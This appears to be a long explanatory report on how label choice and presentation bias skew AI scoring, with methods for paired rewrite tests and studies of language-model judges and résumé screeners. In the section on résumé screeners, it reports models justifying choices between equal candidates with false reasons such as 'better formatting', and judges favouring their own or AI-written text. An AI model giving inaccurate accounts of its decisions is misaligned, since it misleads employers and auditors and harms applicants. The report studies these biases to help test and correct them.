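Many organisations train models on whatever records they already have. Suppose 60% of the rent fund's applicants are in serious need, whether their forms are tidy or messy. The fund records need as confirmed only when an applicant returns a follow-up form, which 90% of the tidy applicants and 50% of the messy ones do. If returning the form is unrelated to need within each group, the records will show confirmed need for 54% of the tidy applicants and 30% of the messy ones. A model trained on that label will learn to predict greater need for applicants with tidy forms.

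Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses it as Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 otherwise. The mistake in the example is treating a missing answer as a "no". If the fund dropped the unreturned forms, both groups would show 60%, but only because the people who returned their forms were typical of their group. Investigations have the same problem, as with Rotterdam's risk score for welfare fraud, because officials learn the outcome only for people they chose to investigate.

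A label can also be complete and accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines it at a large academic hospital. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs.

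The algorithm met that standard. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their need, even though the algorithm did not use race.

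Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients and features, with the same method, changing only the label the models learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is unusually strong evidence that the choice of label caused the difference.

Like a neat file, medical cost partly reflects how much contact a person has had with an institution and how well that contact went, although it is not a presentation feature. If past approvals depended on applicants' skill with paperwork, a model that predicts approvals accurately will score applicants partly on that skill. The health study makes this plausible for benefits but did not test it.

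Later work supports the diagnosis. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new label combining cost and health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) kept the cost label but removed past spending and demographic details, leaving 128 of 150 features. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every programme size they examined. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the target if, among otherwise similar cases, the feature rises with the label but falls with the target.

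Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, analyzed synthetic patient records that the original team had released, converting the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was nearly perfect, 1.35 against an actual 1.36, but it hid large errors within groups. Predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for the third of records from patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for healthier patients. A new model trained on cost made errors for the same groups, while the audit found no such errors in one trained on health.

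### Preferences that a prompted model brings with it

Any preference for polish that a language-model judge doesn't get from its prompt comes from its training, which usually has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In the second, developers adjust it with a reward model or directly with human preferences, which can pass the raters' tastes on to the model.

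The first stage could produce a preference for familiar wording. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lee's misspellings would raise the perplexity. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than expert raters did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found a similar pattern whether or not the judge had written the text, and proposed that models rate their own answers highly because the wording is familiar.

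That explanation of self-preference looks incomplete. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), even among the quarter of texts most familiar to them, judges still favoured their own answers to coding problems. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better. Judges may still prefer familiar wording, which is what matters for Lee, but these results make self-preference weak evidence that they do.

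The second stage may explain why judge models favor visible formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the codes that produce headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Raters' tastes in preference data could produce this pattern, but the comparison does not show what caused it.

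The choice of model matters too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges preferred longer responses, and suggests that their training may explain why the fourth did not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models differed in their values, even when the researchers controlled the source and quantity of preference data. It is a guess that preferences about presentation carry over in the same way, but an organisation that switches judges should still assume that the new judge may give polish a different weight.

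### Whether weighting polish is simply correct inference

A statistician could defend the regression's use of polish, because polish carried information about merit and using it cut the error from 0.50 to 0.43. An employer who ignores polish will turn down some better applicants in favour of worse ones. This defence holds when the labels measure the target, applicants write under the same conditions as those in the training data, and the organisation wants only the smallest average error.

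The first two conditions are questions of fact, and either can fail without the old data showing it. AI help raised the error to 0.59, and the reviewers' preference for polish raised it to 0.52. An employer who relies on this defence therefore needs recent labels that were not influenced by polish.

The third condition is about what the organisation owes people. Suppose two tenants have equal need and equal evidence, but one's statement is a standard deviation more polished than average and the other's is a standard deviation less. With a weight of 0.29, their scores differ by 0.57, which could easily decide who gets the rent money. Even if polish predicts need on average, these two tenants have the same need, so a public fund with a duty to treat equal need equally should not rank them by polish.

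Noise in the evidence also separates people with equal need, but much of that noise will change from one application to the next, while someone who writes badly will probably lose points every time. Meeting the duty still does some harm, because dropping polish raises the average error to 0.50 and some needier people will lose out. Better evidence would reduce that harm. If the fund halved the variance of the noise, perhaps by phoning applicants, the average error without polish would be 0.33.

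### What to inspect

An evaluator should start by asking who made the labels, what instructions they followed and whether they could see the presentation. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends asking before deployment what the predicted quantity measures, and for whom. For a benefits model, an official should be able to say whether a "1" in the file means that a claimant was in need, that a caseworker approved the claim or that the claimant returned a form. Checking a label does not always require a large data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that its developers tried on 1,024 records from the health-cost data, 3% of those available, to find which label produced the least bias.

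The next step is to establish what each missing field means. A blank may mean zero or "does not apply", or it may mean that nobody asked the question or that the answer was lost in a file transfer. In the audit by Modenesi and colleagues, the commercial score overstated illness most for patients with high past costs but no routine laboratory tests, predicting 0.92 conditions when they had 0.20. Filled fields can mislead as well. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis predicted stroke, apparently because they marked people who used a lot of health care. For the rent fund, someone could phone a sample of applicants who left the income field blank, find out how many had no other income, and check how the old decisions treated them.

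Finally, the evaluator can compare accepted and rejected cases on length, spelling errors, blank fields and other presentation features. For a reward model, this means counting how often raters chose the response with more of a feature. A large difference shows that the model could have learned from polish, but it does not identify the route. Comparing cases with equal evidence in the file does not identify it either, because polish predicts merit among such cases even when the labels are unbiased.

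It is more useful to compare cases with equal merit or need, as judged by someone who never saw the presentation. In the regression, honest labels do not vary with polish among applicants of equal merit, while the biased reviewers' labels rise by 0.3 for each standard deviation of polish. Independent judgments also contain errors, so a small remaining difference is only weak evidence of bias. The evaluator should also split the cases by date, in case the link between polish and merit has changed.

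A fund that only prompts a language model can inspect the prompt and whatever the developer has published about training. These seldom show how much weight the model puts on polish, so the fund still has to test the model directly.

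## Building a test that changes presentation and nothing else

A *paired test* scores two versions of one submission that differ in presentation but not in substance. Evaluators need one because ordinary scores, however many there are, may not separate a preference for good content from a preference for good form. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove this for a simple model of several language-model judges scoring the same answers. The judges' scores are x = uq + vc, where q is an answer's quality, c is a nuisance such as its formatting, and u and v represent how strongly each judge responds to q and c, respectively. If q and c vary independently and to the same degree, swapping u and v leaves the pattern of scores unchanged, so nobody could tell from the scores whether the judges agree because of quality or because of formatting.

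Deliberately changing only the formatting solves the problem. If quality stays fixed and formatting changes by d, the quality term uq cancels and the two scores differ by vd, plus random noise.

For the rent fund, the procedure would be:

1. Choose the presentation features to vary, such as length, spelling or layout.
2. Take a set of applications and write a second version of each that changes one feature.
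3. Check that no fact has appeared or disappeared, and discard the pairs that fail.
4. Score every version separately, with the same model, prompt and settings.
5. Score some unchanged versions again, to see how often decisions change by themselves.
6. Compare the changes that follow rewriting with the changes that follow rescoring.

The fund should finalize the list of features to test before it sees any scores. If it tests 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm.

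### Choosing the applications and the rewriter

Real applications contain the digressions, blanks and spelling mistakes that the system will meet in use, so they give a better estimate of how many decisions presentation changes. But the tester can know for certain which applicant has the stronger case only if the applications are invented. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had AI models list the required and preferred qualifications in 186 job descriptions and write résumés that met exactly the requirements. They then removed some required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or added some preferred ones to create a stronger one. Writing new cases also avoids the risk that a model has seen them in training, as it may have with published ones.

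A program is the safest rewriter for changes that a rule can describe, such as removing headings or misspelling one word in ten. A person can make clumsy prose fluent while checking that the meaning stays the same, but works slowly and adds their own style. AI is flexible and cheap. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60. But AI models also make changes that nobody requested. An AI judge may also favour text from its own model family, which is why Castleman and colleagues used two different models to write their résumés.

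### Checking the facts

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote five versions of a résumé for each of 102 invented candidates and checked all 510 with a program. Among other things, the program rejected any version that lacked a required fact or included a relevant skill the candidate did not have, and 505 passed. Such a program catches only the errors it was written to find, so people should read a sample too. Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the résumé's summary.

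AI graders can check more pairs, but a model should not check its own rewrites. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two AI graders checked 50 response pairs, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also done the rewriting.

An AI told to "change nothing else" can still change an answer's content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used that instruction to lengthen answers. In its illustration of a longer answer, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes much more technical and gains a mention of cortisol and advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge that preferred this version might be responding to the extra facts or the vocabulary rather than the length. A strict check is to have people list the facts in each version without seeing the other, then compare the lists.

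### Rewriting twice

Even a rewrite that keeps every fact introduces unintended changes. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected typos too. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), cancels out these changes by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

Lee's statement is plain, so an AI would first make it polished and then make the polished version plain again. Dana's would go the other way. If s is the model's score, the effect of polish is

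for Lee: s(polished rewrite) − s(polished rewrite made plain again)

for Dana: s(plain rewrite made polished again) − s(plain rewrite)

The average over all applicants is the estimated effect, and the originals' own scores play no part in it.

Reber and colleagues tried the method on a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening and fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite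 estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method works depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must be the same whether it is adding or removing the feature under test, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has that feature. Tests of length can easily break the first assumption. If an AI adds a claim when it lengthens a statement and drops one when it shortens it, the errors do not cancel.

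Both versions in the comparison are also AI-written, so the result may not hold for a statement that Lee wrote unaided. Comparing Lee's original with the first rewrite measures how much Lee would gain from that AI's help, which is a different but equally practical question.

### Scoring separately or side by side

A language-model judge can score each version alone or see both and choose. When it sees both, the order affects its choice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of 350,000 judgments, found that an AI system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

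No standard correction will fix an AI judge's bias towards answers in one position, because the favoured position varies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model leaned heavily towards the second on a set of summaries. Less random settings don't remove the problem either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), two judge models were inconsistent on about 40% of hard comparisons at every level of randomness tried. A side-by-side test should therefore run every pair in both orders.

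Comparing answers side by side also magnifies small differences in style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, to the answer that a judge had liked less. This reversed 35% of preferences when the judge compared the answers and 9% when it scored them separately. A vendor could therefore choose separate scoring to get a more reassuring result, so the test should use the same method as the real system. For the rent fund, that means scoring one application at a time.

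Anand found separate scoring less reliable than comparison for ranking AI systems, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour score options at certain positions in the list. Using identical scoring instructions for both versions, with the options in the same order, at least prevents differences in option order from affecting the results.

### The measures

For a test with N pairs, the two measures of changed decisions are

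flip rate = (submissions whose decision differs between the two versions) / N

noise floor = (submissions whose decision differs between two scorings of the same version) / N

A decision can be an approval or a refusal. In a ranking, it can be which of two candidates ranks higher, the definition Chen and Xiao use.

The noise floor, or how often verdicts change when the input doesn't, is rarely zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. On one benchmark, the most stable judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, and the least stable changed 5% to 10%. Among the close calls on which the study's main judge ever wavered, about 40% of its verdicts changed. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

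A noise floor of exactly zero is suspicious. Anand's first repeat scorings were identical 99.8% of the time because the software was returning stored answers instead of getting new ones from the judges.

Researchers also measure noise in different ways. Suppose a model approves an application in eight of ten runs and refuses it in two. Yagubyan would record 20%, the share of runs that disagree with the majority. Ayyagari would record 36%, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. Ayyagari's measure is the right one to compare with a flip rate, because a paired test normally compares one scoring with another.

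The other two measures concern preferences:

skew rate = (pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher) / N

miscalibration rate = (pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's) / N

Bharadwaj and colleagues use these definitions. Ties do not count towards the skew rate, so a judge that gives many equal scores can have a skew rate well below 50% even if it has no bias against the feature. Testers should report ties separately. The two rates can differ. If a model and a human panel each choose the longer answer in half of the pairs, both have a skew rate of 50%, yet they could disagree about every pair.

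Human judgments are the obvious baseline when the target is what readers prefer, but they are a poor one when the target is need or ability, because people respond to polish too. Castleman and colleagues avoid human ratings because recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions.

Human votes are noisy as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters on 100 pairs for each feature and report agreement of 72% to 86%. They count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so the figure cannot fall below 67%, and three raters choosing at random would average 75%. Agreement was lowest for length, so a model could have a high miscalibration rate for length partly because the raters hardly agreed with each other.

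### An example with 200 applications

Suppose the rent fund approves every application that scores 0.70 or more. It takes 200 past applications and scores each one twice without changes. Sixteen decisions differ between the two runs, so the noise floor is 8%. An AI then rewrites every statement in plain language, and the fund checks that the facts are unchanged and scores the new versions.

| | Plain version approved | Plain version refused |
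|---|---|---|
| Original approved | 72 | 38 |
| Original refused | 12 | 78 |

The rewrites change 50 decisions, a flip rate of 25%. Subtracting the 8% noise floor leaves 17 percentage points, which is roughly how much instability the rewriting adds.

Of the 50 changes, 38 go against the plain version and 12 go in its favour. Plain writing therefore lowers the approval rate from 55% to 42%, a net effect of (38 − 12) / 200, or 13 percentage points. The fund should not subtract the noise floor from this figure, because random changes are as likely to go one way as the other and so, on average, add equally to the 38 and the 12.

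McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If plain writing made no difference, each changed decision would be equally likely to go in either direction, and

z = (38 − 12) / sqrt(38 + 12) = 26 / sqrt(50) ≈ 3.7

A value that far from zero would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tests. The estimate of the net effect is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 20 points.

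The fund can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the 17-point excess would vary from sample to sample. It draws 200 applications at random from its 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates both rates and the difference between them. It does this 1,000 times and looks at the spread of the differences. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for flip rates.

They also argue that rescoring is too weak a comparison, because models react to almost any rewording. In their tests on medical questions, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than rescoring did. In 12 of those 14, the change no longer stood out when compared with the effect of harmless paraphrases that altered a similar share of the words. The paraphrases have to match the edits in size. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text went from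 5% to 60%.

The fund could add such a control by rewording each statement to the same extent without making it more or less polished. Suppose this changes 40 decisions, 21 against the reworded version and 19 for it. Most of the original 50 changes would then reflect a general sensitivity to wording, which is a fault but does not favour polished applicants. The 13-point loss would still be evidence of a penalty for plain writing, because rewording alone caused a net loss of only one point.

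### Adding pairs with a known answer

A flip is evidence that a decision is unstable, but it doesn't show that the new decision is wrong. Some of the 38 tenants who lost their approval may not have needed the money, so approving them may have been the mistake. Chen and Xiao make the same point about their own flip rates.

A stable system can be consistently wrong. Their comparison included BM25, a formula that ranks documents by matching keywords. Rewriting changed only 4% of BM25's decisions, but BM25 scored the stronger candidate higher in 49% of pairs. It looked stable largely because the rewrites kept the phrases it was matching. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, describes its judges as "precise about scores that are wrong". Running such a judge more times only gives a more exact estimate of the wrong score.

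The test therefore also needs pairs in which one case is known to be stronger, and a measure of how often the system recognises it:

validity = (pairs in which the stronger case scores higher) / (all pairs with a known stronger case)

The fund could copy an application and change only the hearing date, from nine days away to 60. If the model scored the more urgent case higher in only 27 of 50 such pairs, it would be doing little better than chance. It would then be unfit for use even without its penalty for plain writing.

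In a harder version of the test, the weaker case gets the more polished presentation. Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed every instruction with answers that broke one, two or three instructions but sounded more assertive. The fund could pair an urgent case in Lee's style with a less urgent one in Dana's, then widen the gap in urgency until the model puts the urgent case first. The gap at that point measures the weight on polish in days of urgency, which is easy to explain to an official.

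### How these tests go wrong

The fund should report the effect for all pairs and separately for the pairs in which independent readers found identical facts. If the rewrites add claims, the effect will be smaller or absent in the second result.

Features that change together are harder to spot. For example, a polished rewrite may also be longer and have more headings. The fund can find these changes by measuring every listed feature in both versions. It can then test each feature alone, for example by adding headings without changing any other text. If polish affects the decision only when the statement is also long, single-feature tests will miss the effect, so the fund should test the combination too.

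A small change in the average score can hide many changed decisions near the cutoff. If 40 of the 200 applicants score between 0.70 and 0.73, all 40 would lose their approval if their scores fell by 0.03. An average change of zero can also hide gains for some applicants and equal losses for others. The fund should therefore plot each applicant's change in score against their original score.

The flip rate has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out score changes that do not cross the cutoff. Yang and colleagues give the example of a probability that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the decision. An applicant whose score fell that way would be turned down if the fund ran short of money and raised its cutoff to 0.90. Reporting both the score changes and the flip rate covers both cases.

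The last mistake is to skip the rewriting and run a regression on existing scores, which mixes the effect of polish with the effect of merit. In the earlier example, merit and polish had a correlation of 0.5, and the best model that ignored polish set each applicant's score at half the value of the evidence. A regression of those scores on polish would show them rising by 0.25 for each standard deviation of polish. A paired test would find no effect, because the model never used polish. Adjusting the regression for merit removes the false effect only if the evaluator can measure merit well.

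## Testing resume and cover-letter screeners

Most published tests of résumé screeners run general-purpose language models on invented or public résumés. They are good evidence about how those models respond to a screening prompt, but weaker evidence about the products employers buy. Presentation had large effects on small models and on screeners that were given little besides an applicant's prose. The effects were much smaller when a capable model was also given a full CV.

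### Stable decisions and correct decisions

Chen and Xiao used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to invent 102 candidates. Each of 17 occupations had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. Each candidate had a bullet-point résumé and four variants of it: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled words that software can produce when extracting text from a file. Six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored each résumé separately. When two candidates were compared, the one with the higher score won.

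Llama 3.1 8B, the most valid of the six models, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but 29.6% of its decisions changed when only the presentation changed. Across all six models, that share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

Both résumés in a pair changed form together, so neither candidate had the more polished version. A flip therefore means the new form moved the two scores by different amounts. That is a fault, but it isn't evidence that the models prefer polish. Chen and Xiao did not test a pool that mixes polished and plain résumés, which might produce more flips.

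The flip rate also counts ties that become narrow wins. In each occupation, three of the 15 possible pairs matched equally strong candidates, so a tiny change in score could flip the decision. Even if all of those comparisons had flipped, Llama 3.1 8B would still have changed about 12% of its decisions between candidates of different strength. Chen and Xiao report no noise floor, so some of the flips may be random.

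The paper breaks down the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Jumbled text changed 47% of its decisions, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and extra words 25%. The paper treats this order as illustrative because the model was not clearly better than keyword matching at finding the stronger candidate. If the result for jumbled text holds more widely, it is a particular problem for applicants because they seldom see the text that an employer's software extracts from their file.

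Keyword matching looked stable in this study largely because the rewrites kept the matched phrases, but it can also favor weaker candidates. *Decision Traces* (2026) reports that the keywords screening software used to measure insurance agents' experience in hiring were "anti-predictive", meaning that better matches went with worse results.

Castleman and colleagues included larger models in their test. Each model was given two résumés and could choose one or declare a tie. The ranges in the table come from using two AI models to write the résumés. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

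| Model | Chose the stronger candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger candidate, three apart | Declared a tie between equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

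When the better models failed, they usually rated the candidates as tied even though one was stronger. GPT-5 missed the stronger candidate in about 6.5% of pairs, but nine in ten of those failures were ties, so it chose the weaker candidate less than 1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the most valid model in Chen and Xiao's test, made most of its errors by choosing the weaker candidate. The flip rates from that test may therefore be a poor guide to the stronger models employers can use.

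The equal candidates had the same qualifications in different words, plus names, awards or memberships that suggested different races and genders. The 98% for GPT-5 is good evidence that ordinary rewording rarely sways a strong model that can declare a tie, but an employer who demands a strict ranking removes that option. Models also did worse on real résumés from a Reddit forum, choosing the stronger candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

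Some models justified choosing between equal candidates with false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. An employer therefore can't rely on a screener's explanations to find out whether it scores presentation, because they may include false reasons or omit real influences.

### How the question changes the answer

A screener can shortlist or reject applicants, score them, fill in a checklist or compare them with each other. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how the choice of format affects a model's response to qualifications. They created 210 résumés, 15 for each of 14 jobs in India. For each job, one résumé had exactly the required qualifications, and the others lacked up to three of them or had up to three extra qualifications that the employer preferred. Four open-weight models, much larger than Chen and Xiao's, judged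 each résumé 20 times.

Adding or removing three qualifications changed scores out of 100 most reliably, followed by grades from 1 to 5 and then shortlist decisions. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, but the model shortlisted every version every time.

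Roy and colleagues did not vary polish in this experiment, but a screener that shortlists almost everyone will have a low flip rate whatever the tester changes. A vendor's low flip rate therefore means little unless the screener's decisions change when the tester removes a required qualification.

Using a checklist to make the model look for facts doesn't fully solve the problem. All four models reliably noticed extra qualifications, but their success at noticing missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

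Comparing applicants side by side introduced the usual order effects. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

The same score means different things from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions, and found cutoffs ranging from 53 to 73. An employer who switches models but keeps the old cutoff could change who gets shortlisted without noticing.

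### Cover letters from eleven AI models

Many job applicants now write their applications with AI, and employers use AI to screen them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of writing tool affects an applicant's score. The researchers matched each of ten real job advertisements with 50 real CVs, half of them a close fit and half a moderate one. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone or both. The researchers ran each evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000.

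Because the candidate stays the same while the writer changes, a consistent gap between writers must come from the letters. The gap may partly reflect differences in content as well as presentation. Pagan and colleagues told the writers to leave out anything they were unsure about, but two models can still pick different facts from the same CV.

When the scorers saw only the letter, their scores clearly depended on which model had written it. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 above. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the scorers could also see the CV, the largest advantage for any model fell to 0.12 points, and letters by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.05 below the average. For comparison, when a model scored the same CV and letter four times, its scores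 typically differed from their average by about 0.29 points.

A small advantage can still decide who gets an interview. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues split each group of 50 candidates into a top and a bottom half by each scorer's ratings of their CVs. They gave candidates in the top half cover letters written by one model and those in the bottom half letters written by another. They then counted how many of the top 25 fell out of the top half when the scorer rated the CV and letter together.

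In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters. This mismatch displaced 7.3% of the stronger candidates, or about 1.8 out of 25. Another 8.2% on average, or about two out of 25, lost their places even when the same model wrote everyone's letter. In total, about four of the 25 dropped out, nearly half of them because different models wrote the two groups' letters.

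The 8.2% that Pagan and colleagues treat as a noise floor is probably higher than the rate at which decisions change for no reason. It doesn't come from rescoring unchanged files. The scorer first received a CV and then a CV with a letter, and the letter may have provided good reasons to change the order. The figure is still a fair baseline for the effect of mismatched writers.

The 1.8 is also an average over nine scorers. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the worst pairings displaced about 3.2 of the 25. In a real pool, strong and weak applicants would use a mix of tools, so the typical effect should be smaller than in these extreme pairings.

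An employer who wants a neutral scorer has to test it on the documents it will score in use. Of the nine models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased towards particular writers when given only cover letters, and the least biased when also given CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased when the CV was added, which made it the most biased of the nine.

The letters did little to help the scorers tell candidates apart. Close-fit candidates scored on average 2.25 points more than moderate-fit ones with the CV alone, 1.89 points more with the letter alone and 2.12 points more with both. An employer that receives mostly AI-written letters may therefore lose little by not asking for them.

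### Whether echoing the advertisement is polish or fit

Pagan and colleagues also found that, when the scorers were given only letters, the feature most strongly linked to higher scores was similarity to the job advertisement, measured by comparing numerical summaries of the two texts. Its average coefficient was 0.83, compared with 0.30 for readability, the next strongest feature. All nine scorers also gave higher scores to letters with more words, longer words and a more assertive tone, and lower scores to letters with more paragraphs.

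Closeness to the advertisement may be a sign of fit, because someone who has done similar work has more to say about the tasks it mentions. The close-fit candidates in this study were, by design, those whose CVs most resembled the advertisement, so accurate letters about them would resemble it too. Part of the 0.83 could therefore be a proper reward for relevant experience.

A language model can repeat an employer's phrases for any candidate. Letters for the moderate-fit candidates were closer to the advertisement than to the candidate's own CV, while letters for the close-fit candidates were slightly closer to the CV. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the writers echoed the advertisement to make up for weaker experience.

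The results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that at least some of the reward was for polish. Its letters were the closest to the advertisement, but not because its candidates were better, since all the writers worked from the same CVs. Its advantage also disappeared when the scorers could check the letters against the CVs. This is not conclusive, because its letters differed from the others in other ways too.

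A paired test could separate the two explanations by stating the same facts in different words. If an advertisement asks for experience in "customer acquisition", one letter could use that phrase and the other could say that the applicant won new customers. If the first letter scored higher, the difference would be due to wording. The test should include the CV, because when the scorers saw both the CV and the advertisement, they rewarded letters as strongly for resembling the CV as for resembling the advertisement.

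### A preference for AI-written summaries

An AI wrote every letter in that study. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, compared AI writing with human writing, using 2,245 résumés written by jobseekers before language models were in wide use. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. It then chose between its own version and the jobseeker's, seeing only the two summaries and no job advertisement.

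After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summaries than the jobseekers'. The gap for GPT-4o was 82 points, so it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the jobseeker's about 9%. The preference was weaker, but still strong for most models, when the AI had only revised the jobseeker's summary.

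The AI summaries may simply have been clearer. To check, Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge samples of the pairs without knowing who wrote each one. The three models in this check consistently chose their own version even when the judges preferred the jobseeker's. So the quality of the text, as people judged it, doesn't fully explain the models' choices, though a panel of 18 is small.

The word "self-preferencing" in the title fits the evidence less well. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it tended to choose DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over the other two models', but by only 12% and 15.5% after adjustment. When measured against the human judgments, none of the three models significantly favoured itself over another AI. Most of the effect looks like a general preference for AI-written prose.

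Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each round had five candidates, who appeared once with their own summary and once with the AI's, and a model picked four of the ten versions. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the widest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Nobody has measured such a gap in an employer's real shortlists.

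These effects are far larger than the ones Pagan and colleagues found when the model could see the CV. Their study compared one AI's writing with another's and supplied the whole CV, while Xu and colleagues compared human writing with AI writing and showed the model only a summary. Neither study tested a person's own letter against an AI's with the full CV attached, the comparison that matters most to an applicant deciding whether to use a chatbot.

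Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own writing from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced the preferences to 30% and 23%. The voting result may be less useful than it looks, because Xu and colleagues don't report whether the panel could still recognise a stronger candidate. The small models had little preference for their own writing, but two members that choose almost at random would also dilute a bias.

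### From video backgrounds to hesitant answers

Presentation can matter in interviews as well. In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a company in Munich, that rated applicants' personalities from short videos. An actress gave the same answers in different outfits, and her ratings changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the ratings.

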